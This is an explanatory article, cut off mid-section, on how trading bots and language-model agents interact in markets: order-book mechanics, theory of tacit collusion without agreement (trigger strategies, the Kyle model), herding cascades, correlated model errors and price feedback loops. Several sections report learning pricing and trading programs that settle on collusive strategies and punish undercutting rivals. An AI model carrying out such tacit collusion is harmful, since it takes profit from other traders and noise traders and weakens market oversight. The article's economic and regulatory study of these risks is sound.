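# When trading bots and communicating AI agents interact: collusion, herding and feedback in markets

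## How trading bots and communicating agents affect one another

A trading bot is a program that places orders in a financial market without a person approving each one. Some bots follow fixed rules. Others learn, and the newest are AI agents, which use a learned model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Bots share markets with human traders and with each other, so each bot's orders change market conditions for the rest. When one bot buys, it pushes the price up, and another bot programmed to buy rising assets then buys too, even though no programmer planned this sequence. Economists, computer scientists and regulators study several outcomes of this kind, including prices that stay favourable to the bots at other traders' expense, bursts of simultaneous selling, and loops in which online posts move a price and the price change prompts more posts.

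### How an order book sets a price

Most of these effects pass through the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell an asset. More than half of the world's financial markets use order books to match buyers and sellers, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). Traders can send two main kinds of order. A limit order specifies a price and a quantity, and stays in the book until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. A market order trades immediately against the best offers on the other side. A limit order may get a better price but may also never trade (*Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book*, 2015). When several limit orders have the same price, the oldest trades first. Economists call this arrangement a continuous double auction because buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade happens whenever two of these prices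 meet.

Take an invented stock with this book:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.06 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.04 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.96 | 400 |

The highest buying price, $9.98, is the best bid, and the lowest selling price, $10.02, is the best ask. The four-cent gap between them is the spread. The midpoint, $10.00, is what people usually mean by "the price", and it depends only on which orders are waiting.

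Now a bot sends a market order to buy 600 shares. It gets 200 at $10.02, 300 at $10.04 and 100 at $10.06, and pays $6,022, $22 more than 600 shares would have cost at the original midpoint of $10.00. The best ask is now $10.06, and the midpoint has risen two cents to $10.02. This rise in the midpoint is the order's price impact. If every level had held ten times as many shares, the whole order would have traded at $10.02 and the midpoint would not have moved. Liquidity is this capacity to absorb trades without the price moving much.

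A single order can raise both the best bid and the best ask. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example in which the best bid for Microsoft shares is $24.062 and the best ask is $24.069. A buyer orders 2,000 shares at up to $24.08, buys the 1,700 available within that limit, and leaves a bid for the other 300 in the order book. The best bid is then $24.08 and the best ask $24.09. Bots that track these quotes now receive higher prices, even though nothing about Microsoft has changed.

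For large orders, which traders usually split into many small pieces, price impact follows a surprisingly exact rule. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every account that traded liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. They treated each account's successive market orders in the same direction as one large order, and compared its size with the price move that went with it:

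impact ÷ daily volatility ≈ c × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

The fitted exponent averaged 0.489 across 2,299 stock samples, close to the 0.5 of a square-root law, and c averaged about 0.84. So an order for 1% of a day's volume, in a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, moves the price by about 0.17% on average. An order four times as large moves it only about twice as far. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), also using Tokyo data, finds that the impact of an order's individual pieces follows a square root too and then fades, and argues that the cause is mechanical. If that is right, a purchase raises the price whether or not the buyer has useful information, and a bot that follows prices can't directly tell informed purchases from uninformed ones.

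Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell and who earn the spread. In the invented book, a market maker that buys at $9.98 and sells at $10.02 makes four cents a share. But market makers can lose money to customers who know more than they do. If news is about to lift the stock to $10.50, a market maker that sells at $10.02 loses 48 cents a share. Market makers cover that risk with a wider spread, an explanation that Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces to a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom. By the late 2000s, Aldridge writes, high-frequency trading firms, which compete on speed, had taken over market making on most venues, and early studies found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads. But programs can cancel their orders as fast as they post them. When several do so together, fewer orders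 remain in the book, and the same 600-share order moves the price much further than it would have a moment earlier.

### Three generations of trading bot

The oldest bots follow fixed rules. They take in numbers from a data feed, such as prices, volumes and the time, and send or cancel orders when some condition holds. One might sell whenever the price drops 2% below its average for the past hour. Another might buy 100 shares a minute until it has bought 50,000. Even though the programmer can work out what such a bot will do in any situation, they can't work out how a market full of these bots will behave.

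A bot trained by reinforcement learning finds its own trading rule by trial and error, guided by a reward that is usually trading profit. Its inputs are still numbers. The bot in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) uses the prices and volumes in the order book and its own orders' places in the queue to choose among market orders, limit orders and cancellations. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the method to market making. If other bots were in the market during training, the rule reflects how they reacted, and the builder may have no short description of it.

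A language-model agent is an AI agent that makes decisions using a large language model, which reads and writes text. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies of such agents and related tools. It divides the typical agent into perception (of news, price series and even images of charts), memory of past experience, reasoning, and a module that turns decisions into orders. In TradingAgents, one of the systems covered, several agents with different roles jointly pick trades, set their size and control risk. Unlike a bot that handles only prices and volumes, a language-model agent can read a rumour, question another agent or publish a post. Language models are slow, though, and the review lists latency among the open problems. Races between high-frequency firms last microseconds, so language-model agents are unlikely to displace older bots there. An agent may well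 decide to buy and then pass the order to a fixed-rule program.

### Three channels between bots

Prices connect every generation of trading bot. An order can change the best bid or ask, the number of shares waiting to trade and the last traded price, and other bots take those numbers as inputs. Bots can therefore affect one another without exchanging messages, but a bot that sees a price rise can't tell from the price alone why it happened.

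Agents can use private messages and public posts to give reasons, share plans, make promises or lie. A language-model agent can reply, whereas a fixed-rule bot can at most react to certain words in a headline. Posts also affect bots that process no text. If enough readers trade on a rumour, the price moves, and bots that follow prices respond.

If two firms license the same model or train on the same data, their bots may make the same mistake at the same time without communicating. Aldridge explains the danger through a 1993 experiment in which Gode and Sunder had programs bid at random in a double auction but barred them from trading at a loss. The programs achieved almost as much of the possible gain from trade as people did, because the market's rules compensated for the random bidding. Aldridge points out that this works only if the errors are independent. A market may therefore perform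 badly when its traders all err in the same direction.

When two bots sell after the same headline, the second may be reacting to the first one's trades or posts, or the two may merely share a model. Removing the first bot would distinguish these channels. The second would act differently if it had been reacting to the first, but would still sell if they only shared a model. Researchers can run this test in an experiment but not on a real exchange.

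### Agreement, tacit collusion, herding, correlated behaviour and manipulation

People often cite evidence for one of these five as though it were evidence for another.

In an explicit agreement, two market-making agents exchange messages and settle on a spread of at least ten cents, and those messages are the proof that they agreed.

Tacit collusion, in which rivals sustain profits above the competitive level without any agreement, can produce the same ten-cent spread with no messages. Each bot has learned that a narrower spread wins customers briefly but then sets off a price war that costs more than it gained, so neither narrows its spread. Aldridge's leading example is a study by Calvano and colleagues (2020) of pricing programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the payoff of each action in each situation. Those programs arrived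 at high prices and punished any rival that undercut them. High profits alone do not establish tacit collusion, because two badly trained bots that never properly tried a narrower spread would also stay at ten cents, even with no threat of a price war.

Herding means following what others appear to do instead of acting on one's own information. For example, a bot's own analysis might value a share at $9, but the bot buys it at $10 as the price rises because its model treats other traders' purchases as a sign that they have information the bot lacks.

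Correlated behaviour can look like collusion from outside. For example, agents at three funds that run the same model could process the same headline and sell at the same time, without any information about one another. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* report on AI warns that more advanced AI trading strategies could in future lead firms, without collusion, into increasingly correlated positions, so that they act alike under stress and amplify a shock.

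Market manipulation is trading or publishing to move a price artificially and profit from the move. For example, someone might set up a bot to buy an obscure crypto token, post false news of a partnership, and sell the token to people who believe the news. One operator can do this alone, while the other four patterns need at least two traders.

Reports that mix up manipulation, tacit collusion and correlated behaviour are easy to find. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, described a Wharton School simulation in which programs kept responding to one another's trades without ever communicating. The article presented the outcome as price manipulation, but this is tacit collusion. Its next sentence described programs that buy and sell together on similar signals, which is correlated behaviour. A ban on false rumours would stop neither. Three bots that sell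 within the same second may have agreed to do so, copied whichever sold first, or had the same model. Trading records can't settle which happened because they don't show the inputs each bot used.

### How far firms have deployed agents

The most detailed recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, as reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, including the questions on agents. Among those 105, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, meaning a person must approve certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The percentages overlap because one firm can have several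 kinds of agent.

The four figures cover agents for any purpose, most commonly productivity and coding tools. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) repeats them in an article about market volatility, where a reader could easily take them for figures about trading. No more than 9% of firms, or about nine firms, used agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year.

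Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, also describes the use of AI in autonomous trading and execution as limited. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times story. Human traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while, though they have an interest in believing this. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considers agent use in systemically important functions limited for now, but wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. Worldwide, over half of financial firms are experimenting with agents and around 21% have gone beyond the pilot stage, according to a survey that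 the law firm Burges Salmon describes in *An eye on AI in financial services*, but those figures are not specific to trading either.

The UK numbers were reported voluntarily by regulated firms about themselves, so they exclude the anonymous operators of crypto bots. High-frequency programs took over much of market making long before language-model agents existed, so the numbers do not mean that people still make most trades by hand.

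The survey is more suggestive about shared models. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and the three largest providers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use, according to ifeng.com. Firms that share suppliers are more likely to make the same errors. But two firms can rent servers from the same company and run different models, so the 79% does not measure how similar their trading is.

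### Kinds of evidence

With so few agents trading at regulated firms, much of what researchers know about the newest bots comes from outside real markets, and each kind of evidence has gaps. Researchers can prove mathematically that collusion without agreement is possible under stated assumptions, but the proof doesn't show that real bots meet those assumptions. In simulations and in experiments with language-model agents, they can remove a bot or cut off its messages and run the market again. But they also design the market, sometimes crudely. Only 47 of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely came with explicit transaction costs. Tests that replay historical prices cannot reveal interaction, because old prices do not respond to new orders. Data from real markets record trades made with real money, but Sato and Kanazawa call datasets that follow individual accounts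 extremely rare, and even their Tokyo records identify trading desks, not the software used or the reason for an order. Investigators can sometimes obtain messages and code, but mostly after something has gone wrong, so their cases are a skewed sample. Crypto markets often publish every transaction, but a wallet address does not reveal whether a person or a program controls it. To show that bots collude or herd in a real market, a researcher needs both a mechanism that works under realistic conditions and market data that rule out other explanations.

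## Theory: how traders can collude without an agreement

Traders who know what an asset is worth can collude by trading less, much as shops collude by keeping prices high. When the asset is underpriced, each share they buy pushes the price towards its true value, which reduces the profit per share for all of them. If they all buy less, the price stays further below the true value and they earn more between them. They can do this without an agreement if each expects that buying more now would lose it more in future profits than it gains today.

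### What two speculators gain by holding back

Suppose two speculators know that an asset is underpriced by 12, and that each unit either of them buys raises the price by 1. Both pay the final price on all their units, so each earns:

own units × (12 − total units bought by both)

If one speculator buys 4 units, the other earns x(8 − x) from buying x units, which is largest at x = 4. So when both buy 4, neither can earn more by changing only its own order. This is a Nash equilibrium, and here it is the competitive outcome. The price rises by 8, leaving a profit of 4 per unit, or 16 per speculator.

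If the two acted as one trader, they would buy a total of T = 6, which maximises their joint profit, T(12 − T). Each would buy 3 and earn 18. But if one buys 3, the other earns x(9 − x) by buying x, so its best order is 4.5. It then earns 20.25, and its partner earns 13.5.

| | Orders | Price rise | Profit per unit | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
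| One cheats | 4.5 and 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 |

If one speculator trades 4 units instead of 3 while the other stays at 3, it raises its own profit by 2 and lowers the other's by 3. Competing traders ignore the other's loss.

The price is 6 below the true value under restraint and 4 below it under competition. Informed buyers who collude therefore keep the price further below the true value, so sellers receive less and everyone else can learn less from the price about what the asset is worth.

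### How much patience restraint takes

If the speculators meet only once, they won't both limit their orders to 3, because the best reply to an order of 3 is 4.5. Now suppose they trade a new asset each round, always underpriced by 12, and each can see what the other ordered last time. Each buys 3 as long as both have always done so. If either orders a different amount, both buy 4 in every later round, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

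Whether it works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a trader puts on a unit of profit next round compared with one now. A low δ can reflect high interest rates or a good chance that the opportunity will be gone by the next round. The two options are worth:

restraint: 18 + 18δ + 18δ² + … = 18 ÷ (1 − δ)

cheating now: 20.25 + 16δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ), restraint is at least as good when 18 ≥ 20.25(1 − δ) + 16δ. That rearranges to:

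δ ≥ 2.25 ÷ 4.25 ≈ 0.53

A trader who cheats gains 2.25 at once, but its profit then falls by 4.25 when competition sets in. Ignoring interest, the speculators need at least a 53% chance of meeting again for restraint to pay off. The threat of competition is also believable, since buying 4 is each trader's best reply when the other buys 4. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) find the same threshold, 0.529, for two traders in a standard market model, where restraint also raises profits by an eighth.

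### When traders see only the price

On most exchanges a speculator sees the price but not its rival's orders, and other people's orders move the price too. Economists call these other people noise traders because they trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Suppose their orders add a random amount to the price that averages zero. If both speculators hold back, the price should rise by 6, and if one cheats, it should rise by 7.5. But the price could also rise by 7.5 when neither cheats and random buying adds 1.5.

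The speculators can therefore only make their restraint depend on the price. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how this could operate. Under a price-trigger strategy, traders hold back until the price crosses a threshold, and then compete. Say the speculators in the example set the threshold at a rise of 8, have a discount factor of 0.99, and compete forever once the price crosses it. The noise follows a bell curve:

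| Standard deviation of noise | Chance of alarm if nobody cheats | Chance of alarm if one buys 4.5 | Immediate gain from cheating | Expected later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 31% | 2.25 | 17.4 |
| 4 | 31% | 45% | 2.25 | 0.9 |

Restraint earns each speculator 2 more per round than competition. With little noise, this extra profit is worth about 61 to each speculator over time, and cheating raises the risk of losing it by 29 percentage points. With heavy noise, false alarms end the restraint after about three rounds on average, so a speculator who cheats has little extra profit to lose, and cheating raises the risk by only 14 points. Cheating is then profitable whatever the threshold. Even the best threshold for deterring it, a rise of about 13.5, increases the expected loss only to 1.8, which is less than the gain of 2.25.

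Even the mild noise causes a false alarm about once in 44 rounds. Competition then lasts forever, which lowers each speculator's discounted average profit from 18 to about 16.6.

Green and Porter's colluders limit this damage by competing for a fixed time and then returning to restraint. In their model, firms choose how much to produce without seeing demand or one another's output, so they start a price war when the price falls too low. In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms have to fight them because, if low prices went unpunished, each firm could profit by producing more and the collusion would collapse. They also generally restrict output less than a monopoly would, giving up some profit in good times so that they need fewer and shorter price wars.

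Economists had often taken repeated price wars as a sign that a cartel kept failing, but in this model the price wars sustain the cartel. Green and Porter describe an industry with a 2.5% chance each week of starting a ten-week price war, or about one a year, and note that Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s were close to this. The railways had a formal cartel organisation, the Joint Executive Committee, so their case is evidence that a price trigger can hold an existing cartel together, but it doesn't show that a cartel can arise without talks. Green and Porter thought an explicit agreement was the more natural origin for such a complicated arrangement.

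### The Kyle model and the market maker's response

The example fixes the price impact at 1 per unit. In a real market, whoever sets prices has a reason to change it. The standard model of this comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. An insider knows the asset's value, noise traders order at random, and market makers see only the sum of all orders. They set the price at their best estimate of the value given that sum, and on average break even. The insider's profit comes from the noise traders, whose orders hide the insider's own. In a single round of trading the price is:

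price = prior estimate of value + λ × net orders, with λ = σᵥ ÷ 2σᵤ

Here σᵥ is the uncertainty about the value and σᵤ is the typical size of the noise traders' orders. Doubling the noise halves λ, the price impact. The insider then orders twice as much and earns twice as much, but half of the insider's information still reaches the price.

Kyle's insider has nobody to collude with, but later researchers have added more insiders and repeated the game. Tran and Yu's formulas for two insiders show how an adjusting market maker changes the worked example. If market makers set a price impact of 1 when they expect competition, they raise it to about 1.06 when they expect restraint, because restrained traders buy fewer units for a given mispricing and each unit in the total therefore indicates a larger one. At this higher impact, the two speculators maximize their joint profit by buying 2.83 units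 each, which earns each of them 16.97. Restraint now raises their profits by 6%, compared with 12.5% when the price impact stayed at 1.

Sustaining restraint also takes more patience when market makers adjust to it. A speculator who cheats while the market makers still expect restraint buys 4.24 and earns 19.09. If cheating ends the restraint for good and the market makers return to an impact of 1, the required discount factor is 2.12 ÷ 3.09, or about 0.69. With a fixed impact, the speculators' extra profit comes from the market maker. Market makers who adjust break even, so the noise traders pay for it instead.

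Noise is a bigger obstacle. Tran and Yu calculate that when the asset's value is one standard deviation from what the market expects, the most profitable way to cheat in a two-trader Kyle market changes total orders by only about a quarter of a standard deviation of the noise. The figure rises with more traders but stays below a half if the market maker adjusts. Less noise doesn't help, because insiders shrink their orders along with the noise that hides them.

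Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), who also simulate learning traders, prove a stronger result in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In a market close to Kyle's, no price-trigger strategy can sustain collusion, whatever the level of noise. Colluders need a price that reveals one another's orders, but they also need to trade without revealing what they know, and in Kyle's market these two needs conflict.

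To get around this, Dou and colleagues add investors who ignore news about the asset and buy when its price is below its usual level and sell when it is above. These might be small investors who follow price charts, or pension funds hedging a risk. The market maker in their model also tries to avoid holding a large inventory, so it sets prices partly to balance orders and relies less on guessing what informed traders know. With enough of these investors and little noise, price-trigger collusion becomes possible.

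### What the theory leaves open

Even where collusion is possible, it is one equilibrium among many. Buying 4 every round is always another, and so is buying nearly any amount between 3 and 4 if the traders are patient enough. If the speculators in the noiseless example buy 3.5 each, they earn 17.5, and one who cheats can earn at most 18.06. Sustaining that level of restraint requires a discount factor of only 0.27, yet it brings three quarters of the gain from full restraint. The theory doesn't determine whether traders should buy 3, 3.2 or 3.5, what the threshold should be, or how long to compete after an alarm. Farrell, in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, observes that trigger strategies adopted on purpose need careful coordination. People could arrange that in a meeting, but programs that exchange no messages would have to arrive at compatible rules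 by accident.

A program learning by trial and error also may not reach a collusive equilibrium, even if one exists. A few theoretical results address learning directly. In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues study a market maker and a single customer who each use simple rules such as gradient ascent, repeatedly making small changes in whichever direction raises their own wealth. They show that the pair converges on collusive behaviour, even when trades are small and the market is highly liquid. This is a stronger result than showing that a collusive equilibrium exists, but it covers only one game with two players.

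Traders can also reach the collusive outcome by mistake. In the example, a speculator trading alone would buy 6. If each of the two speculators wrongly expects the other to buy 6, the best reply is 3, so both buy 3 and earn 18 without patience or threats. Tran and Yu prove this for two-trader markets in general, and also show that it fails with three traders, who would all order nothing. Dou and colleagues describe a more lasting mistake, in which traders undervalue aggressive orders and never try them often enough to learn otherwise. This kind of restraint is possible at any level of noise.

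Whether such mistakes count as collusion depends on the definition. Tran and Yu require enforcement, meaning that the response to a trader who cheats must make cheating unprofitable. Dou and colleagues require only that profits exceed the competitive level and that each trader could gain in the short run by deviating, at the others' expense. Two speculators who both guess wrong are therefore colluding under Dou and colleagues' definition but not under Tran and Yu's. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word where there is no agreement or intent. The label matters less than the difference in behaviour. One trader who experiments with 4.5 would end restraint that rests on a mistake, but if the others enforce the restraint, they would punish that trader until it complied again.

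### Crowds, newcomers and anonymity

Real markets have more than two informed traders, and the noiseless example gets harder to sustain as they multiply:

| Traders | Profit each, competing | Profit each, holding back | Cheat's profit | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 20.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.2 | 12.96 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 3.6 | 10.89 | 0.75 |

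Restraint triples profits for ten traders, a much larger gain than for two, but a trader who cheats on the other nine can triple its profit again. The patience required for collusion rises with the number of traders more slowly than one might expect, and the 0.75 needed for ten is still not high for a trader who meets the same rivals every day. Noise makes collusion in larger groups even harder to sustain, and Dou and colleagues prove that once the group is large, adding traders weakens price-trigger collusion.

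Newcomers do more harm to collusion. If two speculators are holding to 3 units each, an outsider who spots the same mispricing finds the price still 6 below value and buys 3 units. All three traders then earn 9 each. Three competing traders would also order 3 units each, so a single entrant removes the whole benefit of restraint. Collusion is safer where entry takes expensive data or technology that few firms have. Green and Porter assume an industry that stays stable over time.

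Anonymous trading makes it hard to punish a trader who cheats on collusion. A trader who sees an odd price doesn't know which rival caused it, so it can punish only by competing against everyone, including those who didn't cheat. Kyle cited anonymous trading as a reason to assume that insiders can't commit to a strategy, since they would have strong incentives to break any promise.

Programs might overcome some of these obstacles. They can react within microseconds, which leaves a cheat little time to profit before the others respond. This would make collusion easier if traders could see one another's orders, but when they see only a noisy price, speed can make collusion harder. If they check the price 100 times as often, a cheat's extra orders in each interval are a hundredth as large, but the net random orders are typically a tenth as large, because random buying and selling partly cancel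 out over longer periods. At each check, the cheat's orders are therefore ten times smaller relative to the random ones, and harder to detect. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), prove that two firms selling identical goods can't collude at all if noisy information arrives continuously and they can respond to it quickly. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested the idea in a laboratory game with noisy prices and found that the advantage of reacting quickly disappeared.

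Builders can also choose how much weight their programs give to future profits. Tran and Yu's learning traders use discount factors of 0.9 to 0.95, well above the 0.53 that the noiseless example requires. But noise raises this requirement too. In the low-noise example with a threshold of 8, a discount factor of 0.95 is too low to deter small cheats. A speculator who buys 3.5 gains 1.25 immediately, while the expected loss is only about 1.17.

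Similarity may be the most important of the three. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models two sellers of goods and finds that differences in patience or in access to data reduce the number of collusive equilibria. The less patient seller has more reason to cheat, and a seller who can't see the other's prices can't credibly threaten to punish. Two trading firms that run copies of one program on the same data would avoid both problems. They might also start with the same threshold, which would solve part of the coordination problem that Farrell describes. Dou and colleagues consider identical algorithms helpful to collusion but not essential. An outsider with a different program could still enter the two-speculator market and take its 9 a round.

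## Theory: how shared signals and feedback amplify price moves

Traders can push a price too far without colluding. They may copy one another or make the same mistake independently. Either way, many of them trade in the same direction, and if the price move triggers more trades in that direction, the price moves further.

### Information cascades

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that copying can be rational. An information cascade begins when the choices a person has seen others make outweigh their own private information, so they would make the same choice whatever that information was. Banerjee independently published a similar model in 1992 and called the effect herding.

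Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $12 or $8, with equal chances, and anyone can buy or sell it at a fixed price of $10. Traders decide one at a time. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier traders did but not their signals.

1. Mia gets a good signal. She values the share at $10.80 and buys.
2. Noah can tell from Mia's purchase that her signal was good. If his is good too, he buys. If his is bad, the two signals cancel out, the share is worth $10 to him, and he flips a coin. Say he buys.
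3. Priya has a bad signal. Mia's signal was certainly good and Noah's probably was, which together outweigh her own. She values the share at about $10.27 and buys.
4. Sam knows that Priya would have bought whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her purchase. He is in the same position as she was and buys too, as does everyone after him.

With signals of this quality, the chance that no cascade has started after ten traders is only 0.04%, and about a quarter of cascades go the wrong way. A trader who relied on a single signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so a thousand traders acting in turn do barely better than one, although pooling their signals would almost certainly give the right answer. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's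 incorrect choices against their own signals.

Cascades are also fragile, because everyone knows they are based on little information. If a public announcement as reliable as one private signal pointed to $8, the next trader with a bad signal would sell, even after a thousand purchases in a row.

All this depends on the price staying at $10, but on an exchange, purchases raise the price. Suppose a market maker always sets the price at the share's expected value given the orders so far. Mia's purchase then raises it to $10.80. With a bad signal, Noah would now value the share at $10 and sell rather than flip a coin, so his purchase shows that his signal is good and raises the price to about $11.38. Priya's bad signal makes the share worth $10.80 to her, 58 cents less than the price, so she sells, which reveals her signal to the market.

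Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews models in which cascades occur even though prices might be expected to stop traders from herding. Trading costs can cause these cascades. For example, at a price of $11.38, a bad signal is worth 58 cents a share and a good one 33 cents. If trading costs more than 58 cents a share, nobody acts on their signal and the price stays where it is, even if it is wrong. A bot with a fixed rule to buy after two purchases in a row does not compare the value of a trade with its cost, so it will copy others at any price.

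### Errors that do not cancel out

A flexible price gives less protection when traders share an error from the start, because their matching orders look like many independent opinions.

Suppose N traders each estimate a share's value. Their errors average zero and have a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two traders have a correlation of r. Then:

variance of the average error = s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ N)

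More traders shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The square root of the variance gives the typical size of the average error:

| Traders | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s | 1.00s | 1.00s |
| 10 | 0.32s | 0.44s | 0.61s |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.33s | 0.55s |
| 1,000 | 0.03s | 0.32s | 0.55s |

If traders' errors have a correlation of 0.3, increasing the number of traders from a hundred to a thousand barely makes their average more reliable. The average of a thousand such traders is only about as reliable as that of 3.3 independent traders (1 ÷ 0.3). The formula assumes that all traders count equally and that every pair is equally correlated. A few very large traders would make the average even less reliable.

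Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated the correlation for language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's orders explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models would still leave about half of that, 0.010. More capable models agreed more with one another, while models from the same company did not agree noticeably more than others. But the remainder isn't all error, since it includes reasonable responses to the price trends and analysts' views in the scenarios. The evidence for the capability finding is also thin, since it comes from 21 pairs drawn from only seven models.

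*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates the same effect in dollars. In its model, a firm with one agent must set aside $2,245 to cover 99% of possible losses from the agent's errors. With 256 independent agents, the firm needs $153 per agent. If all 256 use the same base model, it needs $782 per agent.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applies this reasoning to AI agents that manage savings for millions of clients, and calls the limit a monoculture floor. Two clients' agents may agree because they use the same provider's model, or because different providers' models give similar answers:

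average correlation = (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)

H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. Kohli sets it at 0.66, using consumer chatbot figures from September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of use. Kohli takes the correlation between providers, c, from Ross and colleagues, who put it at 0.48. The share of each agent's view that reflects its own client's circumstances, h, is assumed to be 0.4. These values give an average correlation of 0.49, so the agents amount to about two independent decision-makers, however many clients they serve. Spreading the clients over very many small providers would raise this number only to 3.5. Changing the assumed value of h has a larger effect, since an h of 0.8 would raise the number to about six.

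In Kohli's simulation of 20 stocks, market-wide selling came from automatic risk rules, which cut clients' holdings when volatility rose or losses passed a limit. The simulated agents follow rules and are not actual language models. Their shared opinions crowded them into the same stocks but produced little selling overall, because an agent that prefers one stock to another buys the first and sells the second. The agent-driven fall that occurs in only 1% of five-day periods grew from 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%.

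Concentration did matter when a provider's model went wrong. A short run of wrongly pessimistic signals lowered the market by about 1.05% when the provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

### How feedback multiplies a move

Automatic selling can feed on itself, because sales lower the price and the lower price triggers more sales. The gain, g, measures how strongly. If a 1% fall causes enough selling to lower the price by another 0.5%, the gain is 0.5. That 0.5% fall then causes one of 0.25%, and so on:

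total move = first move × (1 + g + g² + …) = first move ÷ (1 − g)

At a gain of 0.5, an initial 1% fall grows to 2% in total. At 0.8 it grows to 5%, and at 0.95 to 20%. The closer the gain is to 1, the more a small increase in it adds to the total fall. At 1 or above, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and the price keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it.

Two booksellers on Amazon produced a loop of this kind in 2011. Amazon let outside sellers use programs that set prices based on competitors' prices, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011). The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, and began tracking them. Eisen explains in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that once a day profnath's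 program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and bordeebook's program then set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% in each round. Eisen's records confirm the multipliers. Applying them repeatedly to profnath's first-day price of $1,730,045.91 gives a bordeebook price within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 he saw the next day. Each increase was 1.27 times the last, so the gain was above 1 and the rise had no limit. From an ordinary price of $135, the programs would have needed about 51 rounds to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed.

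Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have bought profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin. If bordeebook had charged only 0.1% more than profnath, the product of the multipliers would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have drifted down. The prices could keep rising without anyone buying the book, whereas on a stock exchange, owners of an absurdly expensive share would rush to sell it and push its price down.

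### Two attempts to measure the gain

Kohli derives a gain for agents that sell as prices fall:

g = α × π × ε × λ ÷ D

Here α is the agents' share of the market, π the fraction of their wealth that follows the selling rule, ε how much they sell for a given price fall, λ the price impact and D the market's depth. If agents with 10% of the market produced a gain of 0.3, agents with 20% would produce 0.6, and the selling would become unlimited at about 33%. This multiplier assumes that price impact is linear, so selling twice as much moves the price twice as far.

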